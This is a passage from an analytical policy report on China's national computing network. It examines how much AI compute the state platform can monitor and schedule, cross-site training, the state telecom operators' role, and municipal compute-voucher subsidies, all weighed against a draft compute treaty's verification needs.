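110,000 ÷ 1,590,000 = 6.9 per cent

By the end of March 2026 the platform monitored 1.37 million of 1.88 million PFLOPS, about 72 per cent, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of state television. The two shares are from dates three months apart, which is far too short a time to explain the gap between them.

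The schedulable 7 per cent is still a lot of hardware. If the 110,000 PFLOPS figure is for 16-bit calculations, as CGTN's total is, it matches the combined peak rate of about 111,000 H100s. No customer could use it as a single machine, though, because it consists of many kinds of chip at many sites.

The rest is out of reach for several reasons. Many owners need their chips for their own work, and others have already leased theirs out, often for years. Zhou and colleagues compare the market for training general-purpose models to real estate, in which a landlord signs one tenant and relies on that contract for three years. They add that much of this capacity became available in 2025, after DeepSeek released its models and many competitors stopped training their own. Customers also hold back because they don't want their data to leave their premises, find the network connections too slow, or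 distrust an unfamiliar operator.

A low figure at the end of 2025 was also roughly on schedule, because the NDRC's guidelines reserved 2024 to 2026 for pilots and left the large-scale linking of data and computing facilities to 2027 and 2028.

To monitor a centre, the platform needs a data feed on its capacity and workload. To schedule jobs there, it also needs spare chips, software that accepts outside jobs, a price and the owner's agreement. If the screen in Shenzhen shows an Alibaba centre running at 40 per cent of its capacity, the NDA still can't put a university's job there unless Alibaba has opened the idle part to outsiders. The network doesn't give the NDA the power to force Alibaba to accept the job. A law or a phone call from a senior official could do that, and the network's software could then carry out the order.

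Verifying a treaty would require more information than the monitoring platform apparently collects now. Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory told People's Daily that it tracks where resources are, how heavy their workload is and how fully centres use them. An inspector would want the number and type of chips, preferably with serial numbers, and some evidence of whether they were training a model or serving users, since high utilisation could mean either. The platform does not cover 28 per cent of capacity, which came to about 510,000 PFLOPS in March 2026, equal on paper to some 516,000 H100s. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bring any cluster above 16 H100s under inspection. Some of the unmonitored capacity probably belongs to well-known companies that Beijing could easily find, but small private clusters would be harder to find.

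Both percentages may already be out of date, because the total keeps growing. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report on a Chinese industry conference, put intelligent computing power at 2,592 EFLOPS (2.59 million PFLOPS) by the end of September 2026. Schedulable capacity probably grew too, given the opening in Zhengzhou, but if it had not, its share would have dropped to about 4 per cent. Those 100,000 cards would add about 33,000 PFLOPS if each had a third of an H100's peak rate (an invented figure).

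Local plans are more ambitious still. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, a draft for public comment, set targets of 30,000 PFLOPS of centrally scheduled AI compute for 2025 and 110,000 for 2027. In 2027, one city would schedule as much as the national platform did at the end of 2025. Chongqing may expect to grow that fast, with the help of chips in Xinjiang, or it may define "scheduled" more loosely.

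### Renting time and trading rights

These platforms usually sell time on a chip. MIIT's action plan encourages telecom operators, cloud companies and data-centre firms to try selling "card-hours" and "machine-hours". Liu Liehong, who heads the NDA, wants sellers to move from renting out equipment to delivering finished tasks, according to CGTN. A hospital, for example, would then pay for an adapted model, and the platform would manage the chips.

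There is no single market price for a card-hour. Zhou and colleagues describe how sellers operate. Cloud companies publish high list prices, then negotiate discounts and rebates in private. Trading sites gather specifications and prices and introduce buyers to sellers, but most can't run the job. More advanced schedulers buy capacity wholesale and resell it by the task. Zhou and colleagues are developing a rival system, so they have a reason to criticize existing ones, but their description is consistent with the small share of compute that can be scheduled.

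Cities and provinces, including Shanghai and Guizhou, have their own exchanges. An exchange could have a large turnover without allocating much compute. Zhou and colleagues write that in big training deals the two parties usually sign the contract offline, and the online platform does little more than pass the order through. The MIIT-backed platform's headline results for 2025 were its numbers of users and providers, which do not show how many card-hours were traded or at what price.

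Setting a common price for compute also requires a common unit. An hour on an A100 is not equivalent to an hour on an Ascend 910B, and which is the better buy depends on whether the customer's software runs on the Huawei chip. MIIT plans rules for measuring, pricing and trading compute, so officials evidently considered the existing ones incomplete.

Under a cap on the stock of chips, companies would need a right to hold them, and renting out computing time does not transfer that right. Suppose Alibaba rents 1,000 H100s to a university for a month. The chips still count against Alibaba's share of the national allowance. If Alibaba instead sold the university the right to hold 1,000 H100e, it would have to switch off or give up that many chips, and the university could install its own. China's compute platforms do not offer such rights for sale. The closest Chinese precedent is the trade in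 carbon allowances.

The existing meters would suit a cap on yearly training FLOP much better. If the hospital's 64 cards were H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the job would come to:

4,608 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP

That is just below the 10^22 threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft would require notice and approval. If the chips ran at their full peak rate, the same booking would come to 1.6 × 10^22, which is above the threshold. An official who knew only the card-hours could not tell whether the job exceeded the threshold without also knowing how heavily the chips were used and at what precision. A government that wanted to give each user a yearly budget could still start from these records, but it would have no comparable starting point for a market in holding rights.

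### Training one model across distant sites

The hospital's job can run in one building, but advocates of the network also want to join scattered centres into something close to a single machine. Zhou and colleagues describe China's supply of advanced AI compute as scarce, mixed and scattered. Nvidia chips are in short supply, Chinese manufacturers follow several incompatible designs, and local governments' building programmes have spread accelerators among many cities. If the centres could train a model together, part of this problem would go away.

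The obstacle is the traffic between chips during training, which varies greatly with how engineers divide the work. If several chips share the calculations of one layer, they must exchange results within microseconds, so they should sit in one server. If groups of chips each process different data and then reconcile what they have learned, a cluster of a thousand cards needs connections of hundreds of gigabits per second. Zhou and colleagues keep that traffic inside one computing centre. Engineers can also cut the model into consecutive stages, each of which passes only its intermediate results to the next, a few gigabytes at a time. This is the only traffic that has to travel between cities, and tens of gigabits per second are enough for it.

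Sending four gigabytes at 40 gigabits per second takes 0.8 seconds. Travelling 2,000 kilometres through fibre adds only about a hundredth of a second. If the chips can work on the next batch while the last one is in transit, they may lose almost no time. Zhou and colleagues build their system around this overlap and argue that in theory it can nearly eliminate the slowdown caused by distance.

Networks send data in small packets. On ordinary lines a few never arrive, and even small losses can slow transfers severely. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, wrote in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026 (translated by the newsletter Ginger River Review) that in experiments on traditional networks, a loss of more than 0.5 per cent halved transmission efficiency and a loss above 1 per cent cut it almost to zero. Distance makes each loss more disruptive, because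 more data is in transit before the sender can learn that a packet is missing. On a line of 100 gigabits per second with a round trip of 20 milliseconds, that is about 250 megabytes, and some protocols then send much of it again.

The most quoted figure in this field also comes from Liu, who wrote that tests in China had trained large models across sites 2,000 kilometres apart at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single-site cluster. At that rate, a run that takes 30 days in one building would take about 30.6. The result is plausible if the model is split into stages and a clean, reserved line connects the sites. It is much harder to tell how far it generalises, because the original experiment is difficult to trace and the measured efficiency depends on the size of the model, the number and type of chips, the bandwidth and the baseline. A small model on a few dozen cards would be a far easier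 test than a frontier model on 10,000. Liu's laboratory develops this kind of network, so until someone outside it repeats the test, the figure is best treated as a developer's result under favourable conditions.

Zhou and colleagues report that Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom announced a separate trial on mixed chips across 1,500 kilometres, but complain that such announcements disclose few details. They add that engineers configured everything by hand in most trials, and that none had combined centres with different owners. In August 2025 they knew of no system anywhere that could automatically divide one training job among sites with different owners, chips and locations.

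Mixing different chips may be a bigger problem than distance. The slowest chip limits the speed of training, so engineers have to give weaker chips a smaller part of the model. Each make of chip also needs its own software for calculation and communication. Two identical Nvidia clusters linked by a long fibre would avoid most of these problems. Companies that train large general models prefer matching chips in one place, or at most two or three sites close together.

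Long-distance training would weaken a common assumption about treaty limits, that many small clusters are less dangerous than one large one. If ten centres can train a model almost as well as a single site of the same total size, inspectors would have to count the connected chips in all ten. The definition of a cluster in Scher and colleagues' draft already covers connected as well as co-located chips. If China's network succeeds and the definition is applied strictly, much of the country's compute could count as one cluster.

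### The policies of autumn 2026

The network gained stronger political backing in 2026. In April the leadership made it one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside those for water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. In October the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines on advanced technology and industry. The guidelines include the national computing network, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Zentralkomitee der Kommunistischen Partei und Staatsrat veröffentlichen Leitlinien zur Entwicklung von Spitzentechnologie* (2026) reported that they also cover the use of AI, the building of data centres and early responses to AI emergencies.

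Backing from that level should help the NDA with provinces that are slow to connect, though a line in broad guidelines does not specify how much of its capacity a province should open. On 16 October, about a week after the guidelines came out, Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where he praised the region's green computing industry and warned against disorderly expansion and ruinous competition, Ginger River Review reported. The warning suggests Beijing also wants some control over how much local governments build.

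On 26 November MIIT, the internet regulator and the NDRC published a plan for next-generation communications up to 2030. Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for next-generation communication networks by 2030* (2026) led with 6G and satellite internet. Of the six networks, the plan concerns telecommunications, which MIIT calls the "nervous system" of the economy, according to Global Times' *China's 2030 roadmap targets 6G, computing networks*. The plan also matters for compute because it aims to improve connections within computing centres, between centres, and from users to centres, as ITHome's *6G 网络建设适时开展* reported.

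The planned links between computing hubs and areas of high demand will run at 400 and 800 gigabits per second, with trials at 1.6 terabits. Transferring a petabyte takes less than six hours at 400 gigabits per second, compared with about three months on the one-gigabit line that a smaller customer might rent. The agencies also support building clusters of more than 10,000 cards "in an orderly manner" and call for a unified national platform to monitor and schedule compute, according to Global Times' *China unveils 2030 roadmap for next-generation networks, eyes 6G rollout*. This call suggests that the existing platforms do not form a unified system.

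Such a platform would have to grow quickly just to maintain its share of national computing power. MIIT's five-year plan for the sector sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power in 2030, about six times the 2025 level (Zhu 2026, *工信部：2030年全面建成新一代通信网*). To hold the schedulable share at 7 per cent, operators would need to open about 680,000 PFLOPS to outside jobs. The mix of work may help them, because inference is easier to spread over many sites, and a speaker at the conference covered by 24 Chasa expected it to take up 85 per cent of AI compute.

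The agencies have not yet decided who would control scheduling. Zhang Huawei told People's Daily in June that China would have to learn from practice whether it needs a single scheduling authority and how participants should share the proceeds. He favoured letting the market match supply with demand and set prices. Under a treaty allowance, a market would work for renting out spare hours, but Beijing would first have to decide whose chips could stay switched on.

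## State telecom operators as builders and gatekeepers

Three state-owned telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, own most of the fibre that carries jobs between China's computing centres. They also run data centres, rent out AI chips and operate platforms that assign jobs to computing centres. If Beijing reserved part of a treaty allowance for users without their own chips, such as universities, hospitals and small firms, the operators would be obvious candidates to hold it, although some of those users compete with them.

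### Owners and orders

Each operator is a listed company with a state-owned parent that answers to the state-asset commission. China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* puts the parent's stake at 68.67 per cent. The Communist Party chooses the operators' chairmen and has sometimes moved one directly to another operator. China Unicom's *Annual Report 2025* describes the company as part of the industry's "national team" and lists its political responsibilities before its economic ones.

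Much of the direction operators receive comes through national programmes and signals from senior leaders. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang visited an operator's AI computing site in Hohhot and called for a unified national network with stronger monitoring and scheduling, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026). Three months later, China Unicom's *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026) reported that the company was carrying out the "six networks" programme and had raised its investment in computing by over 80 per cent in a year.

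Beijing can also make the operators act against their commercial interest. In 2018 it told them to cut mobile data prices by at least 30 per cent within the year. But they still have to earn money, and their older business is struggling. In the first half of 2026 net profit fell by 6 per cent at China Mobile, 15 per cent at China Telecom and 35 per cent at China Unicom, partly because of a change in value-added tax. Computing is one of their few fast-growing businesses, so they have commercial reasons to build even without a government request.

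### What they have built

China Mobile reported 112.7 EFLOPS of AI computing power in mid-2026, measured in 16-bit calculations. TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025* puts the figure at 92.5 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. On paper, the mid-2026 total equals the peak rate of about 114,000 H100s. China Telecom reported 46 EFLOPS of its own in its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* and 70.8 EFLOPS in its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026*.

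| Operator | AI compute, end of 2025 (EFLOPS) | AI compute, mid-2026 (EFLOPS) | What the mid-2026 figure counts | Capital spending, 2025 (billion yuan) | Capital spending, first half of 2026 (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | 16-bit; own and rented chips | about 151 | 61 |
| China Telecom | 46 | 70.8 | No precision given with the figure; own chips | 80.4 | 32.4 |
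| China Unicom | 45 | over 45 | No precision given with the figure | 54.2 | 24.1 |

The capital spending figures cover everything from phone masts to data centres. China Mobile's half-year figure comes from Yicai Global's *China Mobile’s First-Half Profit Falls 6.3%*. Its 2025 figure is calculated from Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, which reports planned spending of 136.6 billion yuan in 2026, down 9.5 per cent from the year before. Total budgets are shrinking while the part for computing grows. China Mobile planned to put over 37 per cent of its network investment into AI and computing. China Telecom also planned to cut total spending in 2026 but spend more on AI computing, according to Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). China Unicom spent 37 per cent of its half-year total, or about 8.9 billion yuan, on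 computing. Its reported capacity barely grew in those six months, perhaps because much of the money went into buildings or chips that were not yet running.

If all three figures are for 16-bit calculations, the operators had about 229 EFLOPS in mid-2026. The national total was 1,880 EFLOPS in March and 2,592 in September, so their share was roughly a tenth, much less than their prominence in official plans would suggest.

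Even the operators' chips are not all available to the national network. At the end of 2025, the national test platform could schedule 110 EFLOPS from all sources, while the operators alone reported about 184, so at least two-fifths of their capacity must have been outside the platform. If the state could not or did not make all the chips of companies it controls available, it seems unlikely to manage this with Alibaba's.

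China Telecom also reports a larger total of 118.8 EFLOPS, which includes chips that others own but have connected to its scheduling platform, Xirang. In the first half of 2026, this connected capacity grew only from 45 to 48 EFLOPS, while China Telecom's own capacity grew by 24.8 EFLOPS. China Mobile's total includes rented chips, which their owners may also count. A treaty register would have to name a single holder for each chip, so the operators' headline totals would be a poor starting point.

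### The gatekeeper in Hubei

Hubei Mobile, China Mobile's subsidiary in a central province of nearly 60 million people, shows how the roles combine. People's Daily reports that it has 27 municipal data centres and 42 computing nodes running or under construction. It links them through its own network, with a delay of 1 millisecond within a city and 5 across the province. Its platform, Lingban, sends jobs to these sites and also manages idle capacity belonging to outside owners. A manager there said AI start-ups could get computing quickly this way without a large investment of their own.

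For a start-up in the provincial capital, Wuhan, this is probably an improvement, because it can deal with one seller instead of searching for a local university or firm with idle chips. But when the start-up submits a job, both Hubei Mobile and an outside owner may have free chips. Hubei Mobile runs the platform that chooses between them, and it earns more if the job goes to its own chips. The outside owner has little chance of finding out why a job went elsewhere.

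The national companies combine even more roles. Citing the research firm IDC, China Telecom says it has the second-largest share of China's market for rented cloud servers and storage, and China Mobile says it is among the top three by public cloud revenue. Both therefore compete with cloud companies that need their lines. They also sell AI output by the token, the small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. China Telecom's token platform offers 142 models, and the company also trains its own family of models, called Xingchen. The same company could rent chips to an AI developer, carry its data, sell its model and compete with it.

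### Ways to favour a customer

Price is the easiest tool for an operator to use, because it sells both the line and the computing. On Hanso's figures, the line makes up three-quarters of the bill for some tasks. For those tasks, taking a third off the line for customers who also rent the operator's chips would save them as much as free computing. A rival computing centre that relied on the operator's lines could hardly match that discount.

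An operator can also move a customer up the queue. China Mobile reports that customers use more than 90 per cent of the AI capacity it has in service, and China Telecom reports 94 per cent. These figures may include chips that are leased but idle, but either way little capacity is free. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a working group on standards for data infrastructure, told People's Daily that remote surgery should have the equivalent of an ambulance lane, while model training and film rendering can wait. But his rule doesn't settle which of two training jobs goes first, and a start-up that waits three weeks for its run may lose to a competitor that started at once.

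Network access matters most when a job uses a lot of data or spans several sites. An operator can reserve a fast, uncongested path for one customer and leave another on ordinary shared lines. It can also delay connecting a rival's computing centre.

The type of chip may matter just as much. China Telecom's platform supports more than 20 kinds, and a customer whose software runs on only one or two of them needs access to those. China Telecom has also invested in two Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, which gives it a reason to steer customers towards their products.

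None of this proves that the operators favour anyone in selling compute. But in 2011 the NDRC investigated two of them, China Telecom and China Unicom, for charging rival internet providers more for access to their broadband networks, and both promised to change their pricing.

### Who rents from them

The operators' customers range from ministries to village shops, which makes it hard to tell who uses the AI chips. China Unicom provides government clouds for more than 180 provinces and municipalities and serves nearly 400,000 corporate cloud customers. Its data-centre customers include internet platforms and banks, according to the broker's note *数智转型加速落地，算力与红利双驱动* (Industrial Securities, 2025). China Telecom led the building of a computing pool for centrally owned state firms, and China Mobile runs a medical-imaging cloud that covers nearly 1,900 hospitals.

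Most of these counts include ordinary cloud services, so a city government that only stores tax records appears alongside a bank that adapts language models. Revenue gives a better idea of demand for AI chips. China Mobile's income from AI computing services more than doubled year on year to 5.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's rose by 95 per cent. Outside customers are clearly paying for the new capacity, but the totals don't reveal whether most of the money comes from a few large AI developers or thousands of small users. If Beijing wanted the operators to hold a public allowance, it should first ask them for that breakdown.

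Many customers rent only space and power. China Unicom has over 1.15 million standard cabinets, about three-quarters of them filled. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the full set amounts to about 2.9 gigawatts. Companies that rent cabinets may install their own accelerators, which would not appear in the operator's computing total even though the operator controls the building, the power and usually the cable. The operators' tenth of national compute therefore understates how many chips they could switch off. A treaty would also have to specify whether a chip counts against its owner or against the site where it stands.

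### The 295-billion-dollar plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that Beijing was preparing to have the operators build much more. The NDRC and other agencies were reportedly drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on data centres across the country. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, which would be linked into one network by 2028. The draft also had a target of at least 80 per cent domestic technology.

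The sum averages $59 billion a year. The three operators' entire capital spending in 2025, including mobile networks and broadband, was about 286 billion yuan, or $42 billion at mid-2026 exchange rates. They could not fund the plan from their normal budgets. Bloomberg's sources expected most of the money to come from government bonds and state investment funds, supplemented by bank loans and private capital. Whoever controls that funding could attach conditions to the new data centres, such as requiring that a fixed share of the chips be open to outside users. This would be much easier than imposing the same condition on chips that customers have already leased.

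Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the discussions were at an early stage and that details could change. The NDRC, the finance ministry and the two operators did not respond to its questions. Later evidence supports the report but does not establish the size of the plan or the operators' part in it. In their August results, both China Telecom and China Unicom cited the "six networks" programme, to which one of Bloomberg's sources had linked the plan. *中国经济半年报* (2026), a half-year review by the consultancy EY, noted fast growth in computing-network investment during a period when China's total fixed-asset investment fell by 5.7 per cent. Something large is probably under way, but the $295 billion is still best read as a draft figure.

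The plan leaves out spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work alongside their data centres. That question would matter more under a cap on new chips, because Beijing could shift compute towards the state sector by carrying out its building plan, without taking existing chips from anyone.

### Whether they should hold a public allowance

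The practical case for the operators is strong. Inspectors and ministries would deal with three companies instead of hundreds of universities, start-ups and city computing centres. China Mobile has just set up an Office of Computing Power to plan and schedule its resources centrally, and this office could receive instructions from Beijing. The operators already meter and bill for what their customers use. They also have large sites that could house the small clusters that would have to move under Scher and colleagues' draft. China Telecom says it has 16 campuses in the 100-megawatt class, and China Unicom had seven at the end of 2025.

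Some observers doubt that the state telecom operators have enough experience with advanced AI. China Mobile's Jiutian 35B ranks second in the world among lightweight models, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026), but it has only 35 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. China Telecom describes its newest models as very large, but neither company is an obvious rival to DeepSeek or Alibaba at the frontier. This may not matter for holding an allowance, because the holder's job is to keep thousands of chips running for weeks at a time, and both companies already operate clusters of 10,000 accelerators or more. Choosing which research projects get those chips takes different expertise, which Beijing could get from scientists outside the companies.

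The conflict of interest is harder to resolve. An operator with a public allowance would have to choose between supplying a university's training run at a low price and using the computing power to sell its own cloud services and tokens. The operators' profits are falling, and their minority shareholders expect dividends. State ownership doesn't remove the conflict, because the state-asset commission judges the operators partly on their financial results.

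Beijing could reduce the conflict by separating custody of the chips from their allocation. The operators would house the chips, keep them running and record their use, while a body such as the NDA or the science ministry set each user's share and place in the queue. Shanghai has a loosely similar arrangement. Four city authorities oversee a computing scheme that includes all three operators, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026), and a municipal platform manages nearly 20,000 of the city's 120,000 PFLOPS of AI computing. But the scheme's stated purpose is to turn computing into economic value rather than to police fair access.

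An outside allocator would also need to see the operators' job records, including the jobs they turned away or delayed. Otherwise it could award a university 1,000 chips for a month without being able to tell whether the university got the right hardware on time and with a usable connection.

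## Compute vouchers: how cities subsidise access for AI firms

Several Chinese cities and provinces issue compute vouchers, which cover part of what start-ups and other organisations spend on computing rented from providers such as China Telecom or cloud companies. Officials decide who gets a voucher and how many yuan it is worth. This makes vouchers a little like ration coupons, but they don't entitle the holder to any chips, and a firm without one can still rent as much computing as it can afford.

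### A training run in Shenzhen

Shenzhen, home to Huawei and Tencent, calls its compute voucher a "training-power voucher" (*xunliquan*). The city's science and technology innovation bureau set out the terms in an autumn 2025 guide for applicants (深圳市科技创新局, 2025). For example, an eight-month-old start-up might want to spend 8 million yuan (about $1.2 million) on rented computing to train a model.

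The start-up has to use a provider that the bureau has approved. Under the bureau's 2025 provider guide, each provider needs a telecoms licence from MIIT, a platform that logs how customers use the chips, and at least 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit AI compute. That is the combined peak rate of about 300 H100s, so a university with a few dozen spare cards would not qualify on its own.

The start-up and the provider then sign a contract that specifies the work and the price. The work must be training, or inference that tests the results of training, so running a finished chatbot for customers does not count. The bureau's 2024 rules also covered purchases of model services, which now come under a separate voucher from the city's industry bureau (深圳市工业和信息化局).

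After signing the contract, the start-up applies online. It submits the contract, financial records and proof that the project leader and two main team members work full time in Shenzhen, and it agrees to an audit. The science bureau checks the application, publishes the proposed awards so that others can object, and issues the voucher. The bureau allows itself 60 working days, or about three months.

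The start-up pays its share of the bill, and the provider collects the rest from the city once the job is done. The bureau's 2026 guide to redeeming vouchers requires invoices, evidence of the customer's payment, records of the service and interim results of the training. The provider and the customer cannot have ownership ties. The bureau allows another 60 working days to process claims. The first claims window of 2026 ran from 13 March to 13 April and covered jobs finished as far back as July 2024. A provider may therefore have to finance its customers' discounts for many months, which is easier for large companies than for small ones.

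These terms still applied in 2026. The redemption guide lists the same rates and ceiling, and the bureau's checklist for 2026 applications covers contracts signed up to 31 December 2026. The terms for 2027 are less certain because the city's wider package of AI incentives took effect on 18 December 2024 for two years, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). Officials will have to renew or replace it.

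### What the formula pays

The subsidy is the smaller of two amounts:

payment = min(subsidy rate × bill, ceiling)

Shenzhen's vouchers cover up to 50 per cent of an applicant's computing bill, or up to 60 per cent for a company less than a year old, with a ceiling of 10 million yuan per applicant per year. Applicants whose yearly bill is below 500,000 yuan get nothing. Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) mentioned only the 60 per cent rate and the 10 million yuan ceiling, which makes the scheme sound more generous than it is for most firms.

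The start-up with the 8-million-yuan bill gets 60 per cent of it, or 4.8 million, and pays 3.2 million itself. An established firm with a bill of 30 million would get 15 million at the 50 per cent rate, but the ceiling cuts this to 10 million, an effective rate of 33 per cent. On a bill of 100 million, the ceiling lowers the effective rate to 10 per cent.

The ceiling also affects how much computing the voucher encourages a firm to rent. An established firm reaches the ceiling when its bill hits 20 million yuan. Until then, it pays half price for each extra hour of computing, so it has a reason to rent more, but after that it pays full price. The company with the 30-million-yuan bill receives 10 million yuan, but unless it is short of cash, the subsidy gives it little reason to train a larger model.

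Shenzhen Daily reported that the city would spend up to 500 million yuan a year on the research, development and training of AI models. Qin, in *Shenzhen to Provide Financial Support for City's AI Sector*, described the money as a way to lower local firms' costs. It may also have to fund other kinds of support. Even if all of it went to vouchers, 50 firms receiving the maximum voucher would use it up, as would about 100 start-ups like the one in the example.

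How much computing that buys depends on the rental price, which sellers mostly negotiate in private. At an assumed 10 yuan per hour for an H100, one chip running all year costs 87,600 yuan. The 500 million yuan would pay for about 5,700 such chips outright. Because a voucher covers only half the bill, the same money could help to rent twice as many:

500 million ÷ (0.5 × 87,600) ≈ 11,400 H100e for a year

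China had roughly 2.6 million H100e in September 2026, if the reported national total is for 16-bit calculations. Shenzhen's whole budget would support about 0.4 per cent of that stock, or 0.9 per cent if the price were 5 yuan. That is enough to help a few dozen start-ups substantially, but far too little to determine how China as a whole distributes its compute.

### Terms in other cities

Shanghai offered a larger sum at a lower rate. In July 2025 it announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers that would cover up to 30 per cent of rental costs, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). At the full 30 per cent, the vouchers would support 2 billion yuan of rent. The city also offered 300 million yuan for buying access to AI models and 100 million for training data.

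All three vouchers continued in 2026, when Shanghai's economy and informatization commission planned four rounds of applications. Its notice for that year, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, gives neither a rate nor a budget, so the 30 per cent rate is confirmed only for 2025. The 80 per cent sometimes reported for Shanghai appears in neither document. Some companies in the city's "large-model ecosystem space", a state-backed cluster of AI firms, may get better terms, because the site's operator recommends a subsidy rate in each case.

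Shanghai added a subsidy for manufacturing in July 2026. Yicai Global reported that it pays up to 40 million yuan to companies that rent computing from third parties to develop and use industrial AI. This is four times Shenzhen's ceiling. The commission's measures, *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施* (2026), also fund industrial data sets and models, so a factory could receive support for several parts of the same project.

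Beijing's city-wide scheme is newer and much smaller. In September 2026 the city began issuing "compute innovation vouchers" to small technology companies and start-up teams, as Beijing Youth Daily's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026) reported. The vouchers cover up to 25 per cent of a contract, with a yearly limit of 500,000 yuan for a company in a recognised incubator and 200,000 yuan for other small companies. On a 2-million-yuan bill, a company could get at most 500,000 yuan in Beijing, while a new company in Shenzhen could get 1.2 million.

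Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the capital, subsidises up to 65 per cent of the price of using AI models (Beijing E-Town, 2026). A company buys access to a model through a platform run with JD Cloud, without choosing or renting chips, and the subsidy is deducted immediately. When E-Town launched the platform in July 2026, it had not yet introduced its planned compute voucher.

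| Voucher | What it pays for | Highest share of the bill | Ceiling per applicant, in yuan | Budget, in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, compute | Training and testing models on rented chips | 50%, or 60% in a company's first year | 10 million a year | Some or all of 500 million a year |
| Shenzhen, models | Subscriptions, calls to models and related tools | 30% | Normally 1 million a year, at most 2 million | Up to 100 million a year for model use |
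| Shanghai, compute | Developing and using models on rented chips | 30% (2025) | 1 million for firms in "AI towns", including other vouchers | 600 million in total (2025) |
| Shanghai, models | Calls to outside models, or private copies of them | 50% (2025) | 5 million | 300 million in total (2025) |
| Beijing, compute | Training and inference on rented chips by small firms | 25% | 200,000 a year, or 500,000 in an incubator | Fixed for each batch |
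| Beijing E-Town, models | Models bought through the zone's platform | 65% | – | – |

Districts sometimes add offers of their own. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, sorts companies into five bands by revenue, each with a different ceiling on support, and encourages them to use local computing and domestic chips. It is also exploring deals in which a company would exchange shares for compute. A firm can't always add this help to the city's, because Shenzhen rejects projects that have already received more than half of the contract's value from other public funds.

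Inland governments have begun to copy the idea. In Jiangxi, a south-eastern province, voucher rules from the provincial planning commission, 江西省发展改革委 (2026), took effect on 6 August 2026. The province approves applications and payments, while its cities organise the applications and pay out the money. The commission also encourages cities to create their own vouchers.

### Lower bills, same number of chips

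A voucher gives its holder more money to spend on computing, but it doesn't increase the number of accelerators. If they are all already in use, the holder can get more time on them only if someone else gets less.

Suppose 1,000 card-hours are for sale. Buyers who qualify for vouchers have 1,000 yuan to spend, and everyone else has 9,000 yuan. If they spend it all, the price is 10 yuan an hour, and the first group gets 100 hours. If the city then pays half of the first group's bills, that group can buy 2,000 yuan of computing with its 1,000 yuan. Total spending, including the subsidy, rises to 11,000 yuan for the same 1,000 hours, so the price rises to 11 yuan. The voucher holders now get about 182 hours, and everyone else gets about 818, down from 900.

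If every buyer had a voucher, they would spend a total of 20,000 yuan on the 1,000 hours. The price would double, each buyer would get as many hours as before, and the chip owners would receive the whole subsidy. Vouchers help their holders most when few other buyers have them.

Real markets are less rigid than the fixed-supply example. Some computing centres have stood idle, and vouchers can help fill them without taking hours from other users. Higher prices also encourage owners to buy more chips, although export controls and limited domestic production slow that response. But the big telecom operators have little AI capacity to spare, so the example probably describes the better facilities fairly well. A city subsidy can also redirect compute from users in one part of the country to users in another. If a provider can serve Shenzhen from a centre in Ningxia, a Shenzhen start-up with a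 voucher may outbid a Wuhan company for the same cards.

### Inflated bills, unspent vouchers and measuring results

A subsidy that pays a share of the invoice gives the provider and the customer a reason to inflate it. If the provider billed the start-up 12 million yuan for the 8-million-yuan job, Shenzhen would pay 7.2 million instead of 4.8 million, and the two companies could split the extra 2.4 million. The ban on ownership ties makes this harder. Shanghai also requires an auditor's report that lists the provider, chip model, contract and bank payment for each item. In Jiangxi, officials can recover money from applicants who fake results or claim twice, and bar them from further vouchers.

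An auditor can use usage logs to confirm that the chips ran, but not that the price was fair. Cloud sellers often give rebates in private, so an auditor who sees a payment of 12 million yuan may never see the rebate.

A company could get around the age rule more simply by setting up a new subsidiary. Shenzhen treats each legal entity as a separate applicant, so the subsidiary could get the 60 per cent rate and a second ceiling of 10 million yuan. To prevent this, the bureau would have to notice the connection when it checked the application.

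The announced budgets do not show how much cities have spent or who received it. Shenzhen pays only for completed work, so a firm that wins a voucher and then cuts its training plans may leave part of the money unspent. The bureau seems to expect delays, since it counts vouchers that a firm has not redeemed by the end of one year against the firm's limit for the next. The lists of proposed awards that the bureau publishes for objections would be a better guide to who benefits, including whether the vouchers go to many start-ups or to fewer established companies that each receive the maximum.

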